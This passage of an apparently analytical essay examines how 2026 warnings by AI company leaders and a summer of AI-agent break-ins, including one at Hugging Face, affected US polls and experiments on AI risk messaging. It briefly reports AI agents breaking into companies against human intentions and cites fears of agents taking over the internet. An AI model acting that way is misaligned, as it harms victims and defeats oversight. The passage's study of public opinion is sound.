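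On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower AI development. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon said they agreed. Unlike Hawking, these people built AI systems for a living, and several were warning about their own employers' products.

The warnings followed a summer of hacking incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face became public in July, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then reported others. Amodei cited the Hugging Face break-in as evidence, arguing that a more capable group of agents, equally out of line with human intentions, could have caused catastrophic damage. He also worried that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

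In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, The Straits Times reported. In a September 15 NPR story, *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, Brumfiel (2026) described fears of AI wiping out humanity as surging. Polls that had asked the same question before the warnings can help check whether those fears rose.

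### What repeated questions recorded

Wording affects survey answers so much that only repeating the same question can reliably measure a change in opinion. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys and found that negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all of them, but the percentages varied with the wording.

Several pollsters have repeated their questions. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) includes a series that began in 2021, and YouGov has asked about human extinction since 2023. In March 2026, Reuters and Ipsos began asking about AI's impact on society. They also repeated an older question, about loss of control, in a poll described in Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

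| What Americans said | Source | Results |
|---|---|---|
| They are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center | 38% (December 2022), 52% (August 2023), 51% (August 2024), 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| They are concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov (2023), YouGov and MarketingProfs | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (November–December 2024) |
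| AI is having a negative impact on society | The Straits Times | 36% (August 2026), 39% (September 2026) |
| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind (registered voters) | Reuters | About the same as in 2026 (August 2025), 62% (October 2026) |

The largest change in the table came three years before Coxon resigned. Between December 2022 and August 2023, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points. In those months, millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time. An open letter in March 2023 also asked for a pause in AI development, and in May hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. As with YouGov's British series, nobody can separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of the warnings. Concern then hardly changed for three years,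 although AI systems became much more capable and the warnings continued.

Despite that stability, the two parties moved in opposite directions. From 2023 to June 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 46 to 56 per cent among Democrats and fell from 59 to 49 per cent among Republicans. The largest changes were among liberal Democrats (up from 45 to 63 per cent) and conservative Republicans (down 14 points). Warnings that affected everyone alike would not have produced this split. Under Kahan's theory, the difference would come from people's loyalty to their groups, though Democrats and Republicans may also have heard different news about AI.

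The YouGov figures suggest that fear of extinction can fade. Concern was at 46 per cent in April 2023, just after the open letter. It fell to 43 per cent by November, despite the researchers' statement in May, and to 36 per cent a year later. There is no figure from before the letter, so it is unknown whether the letter raised concern. Concern grew again between March and the middle of 2025, before any of the incidents or warnings of 2026. A rise of a few points after a famous warning is therefore not unusual enough to show that the warning caused it.

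The September 2026 results are difficult to interpret for the same reason. YouGov found a 19-point rise since 2023 in liberals' fear of extinction, but the warnings may explain only part of it. Pew found that concern among liberal Democrats had already risen by a similar amount by June 2026, before the July break-in. The comparison is rough because Pew asked about AI in daily life and not about extinction, but it suggests that much of the increase among liberals came before the events of the summer.

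The share of Americans who said AI was having a negative impact rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September. This is the only monthly change in the table, and September's figure was the highest since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. But the September poll had a margin of error of three points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference is about four points (the square root of 3² + 3²), so opinion may not have changed.

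A slow trend could also explain the increase. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll had already described Americans' views of AI as souring. Gallup found that 79 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in 2026, up from 73 per cent a year earlier. People who were becoming gloomier about work might have been more likely to call AI's impact negative in September even if Coxon had said nothing.

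The question about loss of control relates more closely to AI disasters. In a poll that ended on October 5, 62 per cent of registered voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025. Between the two polls, AI agents had broken into real companies and the heads of leading AI companies had called for slower development. Other opinions did change over that period. For example, the share of voters who thought the U.S. government should not use AI to choose military targets rose from 49 to 57 per cent.

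The summer and autumn may still have had an effect. Concern may have fallen after August 2025 and then recovered, which two polls 14 months apart could not detect. Pollsters also asked only whether AI "could" get out of control, so a voter who thought this barely possible in 2025 and quite likely in 2026 would have given the same answer both times.

Other polls suggest that concern did rise. YouGov's headline for its September 18–21 poll described Americans' concerns as rising quickly. In the UK, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out in the week of the warnings. Both polls took place while the subject was prominent in the news, so they can't show whether the increases lasted. Even the October poll of U.S. voters ended only 23 days after Amodei published his essay. If concern follows the same course as after April 2023, it could take a year or more to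 fall back.

### Whether experts still matter more than accidents

Whatever change occurred in September cannot be attributed to the warnings or the incidents alone. The incidents began first, but companies were still disclosing them when the warnings started, and anyone who read Amodei's essay also read about the July break-in. The warnings also competed with other messages. President Trump called warnings about AI a hoax, according to ABC News, and candidates in the November elections were arguing about data centres and jobs, which gave voters other reasons to think about AI.

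The timing of the Reuters/Ipsos results weakly suggests that warnings mattered more than the break-in. The August poll came after the July break-in became public but before Coxon resigned, and its figure was lower than September's. But the difference may be chance, or people may have taken several weeks to hear about the break-in or understand it.

Interviewing the same people several times would be a better way to measure these effects. This is possible with the surveys in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draw on a standing panel of U.S. adults. The first ran from February 17 to March 20, 2026, and the second from June 16 to July 19, providing a baseline from before most people had heard about the break-in. Another survey in the autumn could show who had changed their minds, but not whether warnings or incidents had changed them, because both happened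 after the second survey. To separate the two, researchers would also have needed to interview the panel in August.

Neri and Cozman's conclusion that experts, not disasters, drive the perception of AI risk has still not been tested against a disaster, because none of the break-ins caused large-scale harm. A narrower version, that experts influence what the public thinks AI risk is, seems to hold up. People cannot watch an agent break into a computer system, so they learned about the break-ins from the companies involved, and Amodei told them what the July incident might mean for the future.

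There is weaker evidence that experts change how worried people are. The people who issued warnings in September 2026 were better informed than those who did so in 2014, and most Americans said they had followed the news about the 2026 warnings. Yet on the repeated U.S. survey questions with published totals, worry rose by about three points or did not change. The much larger increase in 2023 coincided with the spread of ChatGPT, so ordinary use of AI may influence opinion as much as experts or accidents do. A fatal accident or a long blackout would better test how disasters affect opinion, because people could see the harm without an expert pointing it out.

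## Experiments on messages and messengers

Experimenters test whether a message changes beliefs about AI by randomly assigning participants to read that message, a different one or nothing, and then asking everyone the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, politics and earlier worries about AI, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the message is the most likely cause. This is a small-scale version of a comparison that pollsters cannot make, because they cannot observe what Americans would have believed in late 2026 if nobody had warned them about AI. Nobody could compare groups this way at the Harvard event, because everyone there heard the same talk.

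Random assignment doesn't make the participants representative of the public or stop them from guessing what the researchers hope to find. It keeps the groups comparable only if the researchers keep everyone they assigned, or lose similar people from each group.

### How articles about AI's risks change opinion

In May 2024, a team of U.S. researchers tested two mock news articles on 3,165 U.S. adults. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. One group read nothing else, a second also read a 426-word article about AI's benefits, and a third also read a 405-word article about its risks. The articles covered the same topics. For example, the first promised personalised lessons, and the second warned that students might no longer learn to write.

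Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7. Those who read about risks rated AI's future effect on areas such as jobs and health care 0.80 points lower than those who saw only the definition. Their support for developing AI was 0.67 points lower, and their support for federal regulation was only 0.21 points higher. The article on benefits raised the first two ratings by 0.40 and 0.24 points and did not reduce support for regulation.

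These effects may come partly from who remained in each group. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but this rule couldn't remove people who saw only the definition. The final groups contained 1,330 people with no article, 829 who read about benefits and 877 who read about risks. If the groups began at equal size, more than a third of the people who received an article were gone by the end, and those who stayed may have been more interested in AI. Comparing the two article groups avoids most of this problem because the same rule applied to both. Their views of AI's future effect differed by 1.20 points, a large gap on a seven-point scale.

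The risk article also made people slightly less inclined to say that science can overcome almost any problem, and more inclined to say that it replaces old problems with new ones. The researchers interpret this as a loss of trust in science. The result is some evidence for an objection that Yampolskiy left for future work, that talk of AI risk encourages science denial. But someone can believe that science creates new problems without denying its findings.

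Articles seem to change people's views of AI more than short warnings do. In an earlier experiment, 58 per cent of people who read no message about AI supported its development, compared with 55 per cent of those who read a single sentence warning that AI could, among other dangers, end humanity. The 2024 article may have had a larger effect because it was longer, or because it described more familiar harms, such as surveillance and mistakes by machines.

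Critics of AI coverage often argue that verbs such as "think" and "decide" lead readers to overestimate what AI can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this claim with 718 people in the United States. Participants read seven or eight pages about either large language models, the systems behind chatbots, or recommendation systems, which choose what to show people on services such as Netflix. About half read versions with anthropomorphic language, which attributes human qualities to machines. One passage said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", where the plainer version had "the mechanisms behind them".

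The wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including whether people expected humans to lose control over AI. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. Afterwards they rated AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare two hypotheses much as the Harvard study's likelihood ratio did. The data favoured a change over no change by about 147,000 to 1 for AI's effect on society and 37 to 1 for safety testing. The result was inconclusive on loss of control, the subject closest to the packet's message.

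This part of the study is weaker than the rest, because Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers. The questions about safety testing and loss of control also differed between the first survey and the second, and everyone answered the two sets in the same order. People may have sounded less confident about safety testing because the second set of questions prompted more doubt. Comparing the Doomsday readers' changes with those of the 718 people who read the neutral texts would have dealt with this problem, since both groups answered the same two sets. The change in views of AI's overall effect is more convincing, because it comes from a single question and the evidence for it is strong.

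### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics object that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case that year in *Scientific American*. The objection assumes that public attention is limited and that warnings about extinction take some of it from present harms. Some critics add that the focus on extinction suits technology companies, which would rather discuss a speculative danger than the damage their products do now.

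Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this objection in three experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, covered 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, covered 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, covered 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential threats, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

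In the first experiment, people who read headlines about existential threats became slightly more concerned about present harms, not less, as the objection would predict. On a five-point scale, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points and its capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18. In the third experiment, the effect on existential harm appeared again, at 0.25 points. The effect on immediate harm shrank to 0.12 and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

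The second experiment produced the best evidence for the critics. People who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with a corrected *p*-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. In the third experiment, the same rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance (uncorrected *p* = 0.45). This difference and its *p*-value imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.18 to +0.40 points, which is consistent with a small distraction effect but not with one as large as the second experiment suggested. The third experiment probably deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated every harm instead of one chosen at random.

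In the third experiment, people who read no headlines considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Reading about extinction did not reverse that order. Even if people have limited attention for AI's dangers, a few headlines are not enough to exhaust it.

The ratings are an imperfect test of distraction, however, because participants rated each harm separately and could call extinction serious without calling bias less serious. Legislators with time for only one bill, and newspapers with space for only one story, have to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank risks, which forces a choice, but they used the separate ratings to test the distraction objection.

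The post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments as showing that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The experiments are good evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from present risks. They don't show whether it diverts research funding or governments' time, which critics have at least as much reason to care about.

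### Testing arguments for existential risk

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument for AI risk, and then estimated the chance again. One of the arguments, which AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out in full, is that people will build highly capable AI agents without knowing how to give them goals compatible with human welfare, so these agents will end up controlling the future.

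There were ten such arguments and a control. The control was presented as an argument for why AI might threaten humanity, but it claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. This is a better comparison than giving people nothing to read, because it can show how much people change their answers merely because a researcher has shown them something and asked again.

In the main poll of 500 people, 65 per cent gave the same estimate twice, 20 per cent raised it and 15 per cent lowered it. The ten real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 per cent (presumably percentage points). This effect is very small and may be due to chance. The percentages imply that about 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them. If each change had been equally likely to go up or down, a gap at least this wide would have appeared about 7 per cent of the time.

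Arguments about ordinary human activity getting out of hand, for example through catastrophic tools or the speed of change, raised estimates most. Arguments about AI agents as a new kind of rival came next. This order fits the polls in which people feared humans using AI more than AI acting alone, but only about 45 people read each argument, so the order may be largely due to chance.

Participants rated the music argument the third most compelling, but it ranked third from last at raising their estimates. What people say about an argument is therefore a poor guide to whether it has changed their minds. This is another reason to doubt Wilson's pilot, which relied on participants' reports of how a text had affected them.

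The Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of AI's existential risk, has studied real media coverage with a weaker design. In *AI x-risk in the news*, participants gave ratings from 0 to 10 before and after reading an article or watching a video. The researchers then examined whether the change was related to the item's format, its length or participants' trust in the source. Published items are more realistic than invented headlines, but a before-and-after comparison alone has the same weakness here as in the Harvard study.

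The Observatory also asked new groups of Americans to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The share who named AI, robots or computers was 7 per cent in December 2022, 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024 and 24 per cent in a later survey. In samples of 300, the rise from about 21 people to 72 is too large to be chance. But the Observatory recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and its users are not typical of the public. The Observatory calls its method rough because some participants gave contradictory answers or did not take the questions seriously. The surveys show growing awareness among Prolific users, but not its cause.

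### Which dangers people say would move them to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 U.S. adults which messages about AI would make them most likely to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting their representatives. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes. On each of 15 screens, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. The researchers used these choices to score each message, a technique called maximum difference scaling.

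Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, while those about inequality and mental health did poorly. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Participants found extinction less compelling than the alternatives, but this doesn't show that people ignore catastrophes, because one of those alternatives, weapons, also involves potential disasters, such as an attack with an AI-designed pathogen. Weapons messages did best among the oldest participants and Trump voters, who might not respond to other warnings about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that news about global security raised the scores.

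The researchers had no comparison group, and their method measured only the messages' relative appeal. One theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had made people eager to call their representatives, so the ranking doesn't show whether any message made people more or less willing to act. The results therefore can't support the researchers' suggestion that a movement built around catastrophic risk might be counterproductive. To support it, they would have needed to find that people who read about extinction became less willing to act than people who read nothing.

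Each theme also had only three messages, so one weak message could distort the result. One mental health message, in which someone describes AI as a good therapist that made them doubt what was real, did badly enough to lower the result for the whole theme. The other two were about as popular as unpopular. A clumsy message about extinction could have hurt that theme in the same way, but the theme did poorly with most groups, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

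Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result with three psychological tendencies: people avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth, and engage less with subjects that don't touch their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of these applies to AI. A simpler explanation is that many participants thought extinction unlikely and saw no reason to write to anyone about it.

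The authors work for organisations that seek to mobilise the public, including the Seismic Foundation. This gives them good reason to find out which messages work, but they also set out a strategy of campaigning on everyday harms, which their test supports. Some of their evidence counts against that strategy. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The most compelling theme might therefore lead people to retrain instead of contacting their representatives.

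Even if messages about jobs and children produce political action, that action may not reduce the risk of a disaster. Trippenbach and colleagues hope, for example, that anger over chatbots linked to suicides will lead to independent audits and safety tests before release, which would also help catch more dangerous failures. They concede that it might lead only to age limits on chatbots. A campaigner who wins support by talking about children still has to persuade those supporters to ask for a law that reduces the risk of a disaster.

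### Who delivers the message

Campaigners often cite experts, usually through consensus messages, which state that most scientists agree on a claim. According to the gateway belief model, the theory behind these messages, people who learn of this agreement first raise their estimate of how many scientists agree, then become more inclined to believe the claim, and finally become more willing to support action. Researchers have mostly tested the model on subjects such as climate change, where scientists largely agree.

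*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments on consensus messages about AI's benefits. The messages made people think that more scientists agreed. This perception was associated with more favourable beliefs and more hope, which in turn were associated with greater support for AI research and more willingness to raise awareness. The effect worked more through beliefs among people who doubted that scientists could work together effectively, and more through hope among those who were confident in scientists.

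These effects on support were indirect, which makes them less certain. The researchers could randomly assign the message but not the hope people felt after reading it, and hopeful people may support AI research for other reasons, such as liking technology. The results also may not apply to warnings, which would have to work through something other than hope.

No published experiment appears to have directly tested how people respond to learning how many experts consider AI dangerous, or how much those experts disagree. The closest evidence comes from the AI Impacts polls, where one of the ten arguments was that experts gave substantial credence, such as 5 per cent, to human extinction. That argument was the least effective of the ten at raising participants' estimates of the risk.

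A reader of the post suggested a plausible reason. Before reading, participants gave a mean estimate of 24 per cent and a median of 11 per cent, so most of them would have found the experts' figure reassuring. Someone who starts at 20 per cent, reads that experts say 5, and settles on 12 has moved closer to expert opinion and become less worried. A teacher could count that as a success, but a campaigner would probably drop the message. This is only a guess about one argument with some 45 readers, but it suggests the effect of a consensus message depends on what the audience already believed. The 10 per cent median from the newer AI Impacts survey would be less reassuring than the old figure, and a message that "half of researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance" might alarm people whom the median alone would have calmed.

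There is even less evidence on whether it matters who gives the warning. In an experiment using messages about AI's effects on the environment, it made very little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an April 2026 experiment comparing six sources: scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science commentator and an AI system. About 635 Chinese adults each spent 40 seconds viewing a mock post from one of these sources on Weibo, a Chinese social network, about a visible or an invisible AI risk. Participants rated the post's credibility, their fear of AI, and their trust in AI and in science.

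Zhang released the data with a description of the design but no findings. With about 106 people per source, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences between two sources, around 0.4 standard deviations or more. Even if scientists were no more credible than AI companies in these data, a modest difference might still exist.

American survey evidence suggests that AI scientists may not be ideal messengers. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, by Walter, Ophir and colleagues, used a national panel of U.S. adults from 2023 to 2025. People viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general on qualities such as credibility, prudence and freedom from bias, but opinions of AI scientists were less divided along political lines. A warning from an AI researcher might therefore start with less trust than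 one from a climate scientist but lose less of it among conservatives. This prediction is based on survey data and would need to be tested in an experiment.

### Why concern may not lead to action

Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines raise concern, while Trippenbach and colleagues found that extinction is the least compelling theme. These results are compatible because the first study measured a change in belief and the second measured a preference between reasons to act. A woman who reads about extinction may come to rate AI as more dangerous and still choose the message about her children when asked what would make her write to her representative.

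The effect sizes support the same conclusion. The table shows each change as a share of the scale's full range, which makes results from different scales roughly comparable.

| What participants read | Source | What they rated | Change | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five headlines about existential threats | Hoes and Gilardi, first experiment | AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 | 7% |
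| Article on AI's risks | U.S. experiment of May 2024 | AI's future effect on areas such as jobs | −0.80 | 13% |
| Article on AI's risks | U.S. experiment of May 2024 | Support for developing AI | −0.67 | 11% |
| Article on AI's risks | U.S. experiment of May 2024 | Importance of federal regulation | +0.21 | 4% |
| One argument for existential risk | AI Impacts, main poll | Chance of extinction or disempowerment | +1.3 | 1% |

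The article on risks changed people's view of AI's effects almost four times as much as it changed their support for regulation, perhaps because many participants already supported regulation and could not support it much more. A campaigner who measured only how pessimistic the article made people about AI would have greatly overestimated its effect on support for regulation. Supporting a law in a survey is also much easier than writing to a representative about it.

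The choice of scale can also distort comparisons. In their third experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI's capability to cause existential harm on both a five-point and a ten-point scale. The headlines shifted answers by 6 per cent of the scale's length on the five-point scale but only 3 per cent on the ten-point scale, and the smaller shift was not significant after correction. Differences of a few per cent between rows of the table therefore mean little.

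One reason for the gap between concern and support may be that people doubt regulation would work. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford that tested different emotional appeals on 1,200 Americans. Fear and the message's credibility mattered most for how risky people thought AI was. Support for regulation seemed to depend even more on showing that regulation could be effective than on fear, as fear-appeal theory predicts. The finding is more suggestive than conclusive, because a researcher can randomly assign a frightening text but not how frightened or convinced each reader feels.

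Campaigners could test this by showing everyone the same warning, adding an explanation of how safety audits work for half of the participants, and then offering all of them a real petition. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition for responsible AI development in their earlier work but dropped it from the third experiment, and their article is about beliefs. The other studies relied on what people said they thought or would do. Experiments therefore provide fairly good evidence that a message can change what people believe about AI, but almost none that it makes them act.

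### Lasting effects, rival messages and accuracy

In the experiments on AI's dangers, participants generally answered within minutes of reading. Their concern may have disappeared by the next day, in which case it would not help a campaign that depends on how people vote. It may also have grown as they talked to friends or noticed more stories about AI. Hou and colleagues suggest that wording, too, may have effects that build up only through repeated exposure. A later follow-up could show whether concern faded or grew, but these experiments, like the Harvard study, did not include one.

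Most of these researchers showed each participant one kind of message, but people outside experiments also hear opposing arguments. AI Impacts incidentally tested the effect of counterarguments. In its first poll, it listed counterarguments with each argument for existential risk. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later polls, more people raised their estimates than lowered them.

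If changes in either direction had been equally likely, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would have occurred only about 1 per cent of the time. The comparison is between separate polls, not randomly assigned groups, so something else may have differed. It still suggests that a one-sided message may not have the same effect in public, where President Trump and some AI researchers will be telling people that the danger is exaggerated. An experiment could test this properly by randomly assigning people to see a warning, a rebuttal, both or neither, and varying the order for those who see both.

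Few of these studies can show whether a message made people better informed, because most of their outcomes are ratings of concern, support or likelihood, which nobody can score as right or wrong. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) did measure factual knowledge about AI and automation, in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, but they were studying AI's effects on the economy and politics, not disasters. AI Impacts asked participants whether they understood the argument they had read, which measures confidence as much as comprehension.

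Hou and colleagues came closer to measuring accuracy. They gave participants a nine-question reading test and excluded anyone who got fewer than seven right, which shows that a short test of understanding is practical in an online experiment. But they used it only to check that people had read the text, and a reader can answer every question about a misleading article correctly and still come away with false beliefs. To measure accuracy, researchers would also have to ask about the world, for instance what AI agents did at Hugging Face or how widely researchers' estimates of the risk of catastrophe differ, and compare the answers with those of people who had read something else.

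## Studies of teaching people what AI can do

Researchers can check whether people's beliefs about AI's abilities are correct, which is hard to do with beliefs about extinction. For example, a chatbot's solution to a physics problem is right or wrong, and someone who trusts a wrong one has made a mistake. Compared with experiments on warnings, studies of this kind therefore test more directly whether education makes beliefs more accurate. But almost all of them concern chatbots and everyday tasks, so they are evidence about whether people can learn what AI does today, not whether they can learn how likely a disaster is.

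Misjudging what AI can do could contribute to a disaster. People who overrate a system may put it in charge of something it can't handle, while people who underrate AI may see no need for rules on systems that can break into computer networks. A lesson that corrects one group's mistake could make the other's worse.

### What people think a chatbot does

*How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses a poll of 2,301 U.S. adults that the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research ran in August 2025. Some 86 per cent knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, but most did not know how they work. Asked what a chatbot is doing when it answers a question, only 28 per cent chose the best description, that it guesses which words should come next based on patterns it has learned. Another 45 per cent thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21 per cent thought it follows a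 script of prewritten responses, and 6 per cent thought a person in the background writes each answer.

Using chatbots does not seem to correct these beliefs. Among regular users, 27 per cent chose the best description and 44 per cent chose the database description.

People also misunderstood how AI systems learn to write. While 39 per cent knew that the systems read huge amounts of text, 33 per cent thought programmers wrote rules for writing, and 23 per cent thought people typed in answers to millions of questions. The belief in programmers' rules matters most for disasters, because someone who holds it may assume that developers know in advance what their system will do and can fix any fault by changing a rule. The mental models method aims to find such misunderstandings before anyone writes a leaflet.

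The belief in a database is less clearly a mistake than the poll suggests, since many chatbots now search the web before they reply. People can also know that chatbots make errors without understanding how they work. About 51 per cent of respondents knew that AI can make things up, so at least 23 per cent knew this without choosing the best description of how chatbots work. The 51 per cent may be an underestimate, because the question was about the word "hallucination". Another 21 per cent thought the word meant that the AI creates images in its mind, but some of them may have known that chatbots get things wrong.

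The correct answer could mislead people too. A student who learns that a chatbot "guesses words" may conclude that it can't do difficult math or write working software. But people can't work out how often a system's answers are right just from knowing how it produces them.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A chatbot does not normally show how sure it is, so users have to judge its answers from the wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this. They showed 301 U.S. participants 40 questions each, with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. They also recorded the model's confidence, the probability it internally assigned to its answer. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

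Participants generally trusted the models too much on the multiple-choice questions, and they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants were more confident in the right one about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models' own confidence was higher for the right answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time, so it contained useful information about their reliability that their explanations did not convey.

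Longer explanations from GPT-3.5 made participants more confident but no better at recognising errors. The median length was 115 words for the long explanations and 34 for the short ones.

The excess trust may partly reflect the choice of questions. The researchers wanted to cover a wide range of model confidence, which left the models right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right could reasonably have expected better. The choice of questions less easily explains why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

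Steyvers and colleagues scored calibration with a measure called the expected calibration error. They sorted answers into bands by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands that contained more answers:

calibration error = Σ (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose a user asks a chatbot 100 questions. She gives 60 of the answers a 90 per cent chance of being right and the other 40 a 60 per cent chance, but 70 per cent of the answers in each group are right. The gaps between her confidence and the chatbot's accuracy are 20 and 10 points, so her calibration error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 points. The formula uses only the size of each gap, so the result doesn't show that she trusts the first group too much and the second too little.

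Two quite different lessons could reduce her error to zero:

| | Answers she trusts most | Other answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 60 at 90%, of which 42 are right | 40 at 60%, of which 28 are right | 16 points |
| After learning that the chatbot is right 70% of the time | 100 at 70%, of which 70 are right | None | 0 |
| After learning to spot likely errors | 60 at 90%, of which 54 are right | 40 at 40%, of which 16 are right | 0 |

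A user who learns that a chatbot gets 70 of 100 answers right is perfectly calibrated, but she still can't tell which answers to check. If she acts on all of them, she acts on 30 wrong ones, and if she acts on none, she gives up 70 right ones. If she learns to spot likely errors, she can act on the 60 answers she trusts most and be wrong about only six, compared with 18 before the lesson.

A good lesson therefore has to lower trust in wrong answers without lowering it in right ones, which is difficult. In the example, her success rate at telling right answers from wrong ones rises from 50 to 79 per cent (counting ties as half) when she learns to spot likely errors, whereas the participants in the experiment managed about 60 per cent. A lesson that only makes people suspicious is much easier to design, and researchers who test it only on wrong answers will think it worked.

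### Judging one ability from another

People usually see an AI system succeed or fail at a few tasks and guess how it will do on the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 such guesses. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and literature.

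For most pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. When they did, they often relied on assumptions that work well for people but fail for AI. For example, someone who can work out what share of extra income a household spends can surely do basic arithmetic, but the language model Llama 2 answered an economics question of that kind correctly and then failed at arithmetic. It also correctly answered a question about what the philosopher David Hume thought morality was based on, but gave the wrong answer to a simple question about which of two acts was clearly wrong.

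People revised their estimates more often after seeing the AI make an error than after seeing it succeed. Vafa and colleagues trained a statistical model on the survey responses to predict when people would make these revisions, and the predicted chance averaged 46 per cent after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. A teacher who opens a class with a chatbot's silly mistake may therefore lower students' trust in it across many tasks, including some it does well.

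Because people generalise in this way, a more capable system can lead to more mistakes. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user soon learns to give the first model only arithmetic. When she sees the second model solve advanced problems, she assumes it can do all of mathematics and relies on it for single-variable calculus, which it gets wrong.

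To see whether this happens with real systems, the researchers compared eight language models with people's predicted expectations. GPT-4 matched expectations best for a user who relies on any answer she thinks is more likely right than wrong. It came last for a user who must be 99 per cent sure, meaning she considers a wrong answer 99 times as bad as missing a right one.

The reversal was small, however. GPT-4 scored 0.379 on that strict test and the top scorer, a much weaker model called Alpaca, scored 0.392, so chance may explain part of the gap. The expectations also came from people who had seen one answer from an unnamed model, not from people who had used GPT-4 for months. The study supports the modest conclusion that making a model more accurate does not automatically make people better at deciding when to rely on it. This is a reason to worry when organisations give AI agents important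 work because the agents did well at something else.

### Whether people who know more are keener or more afraid

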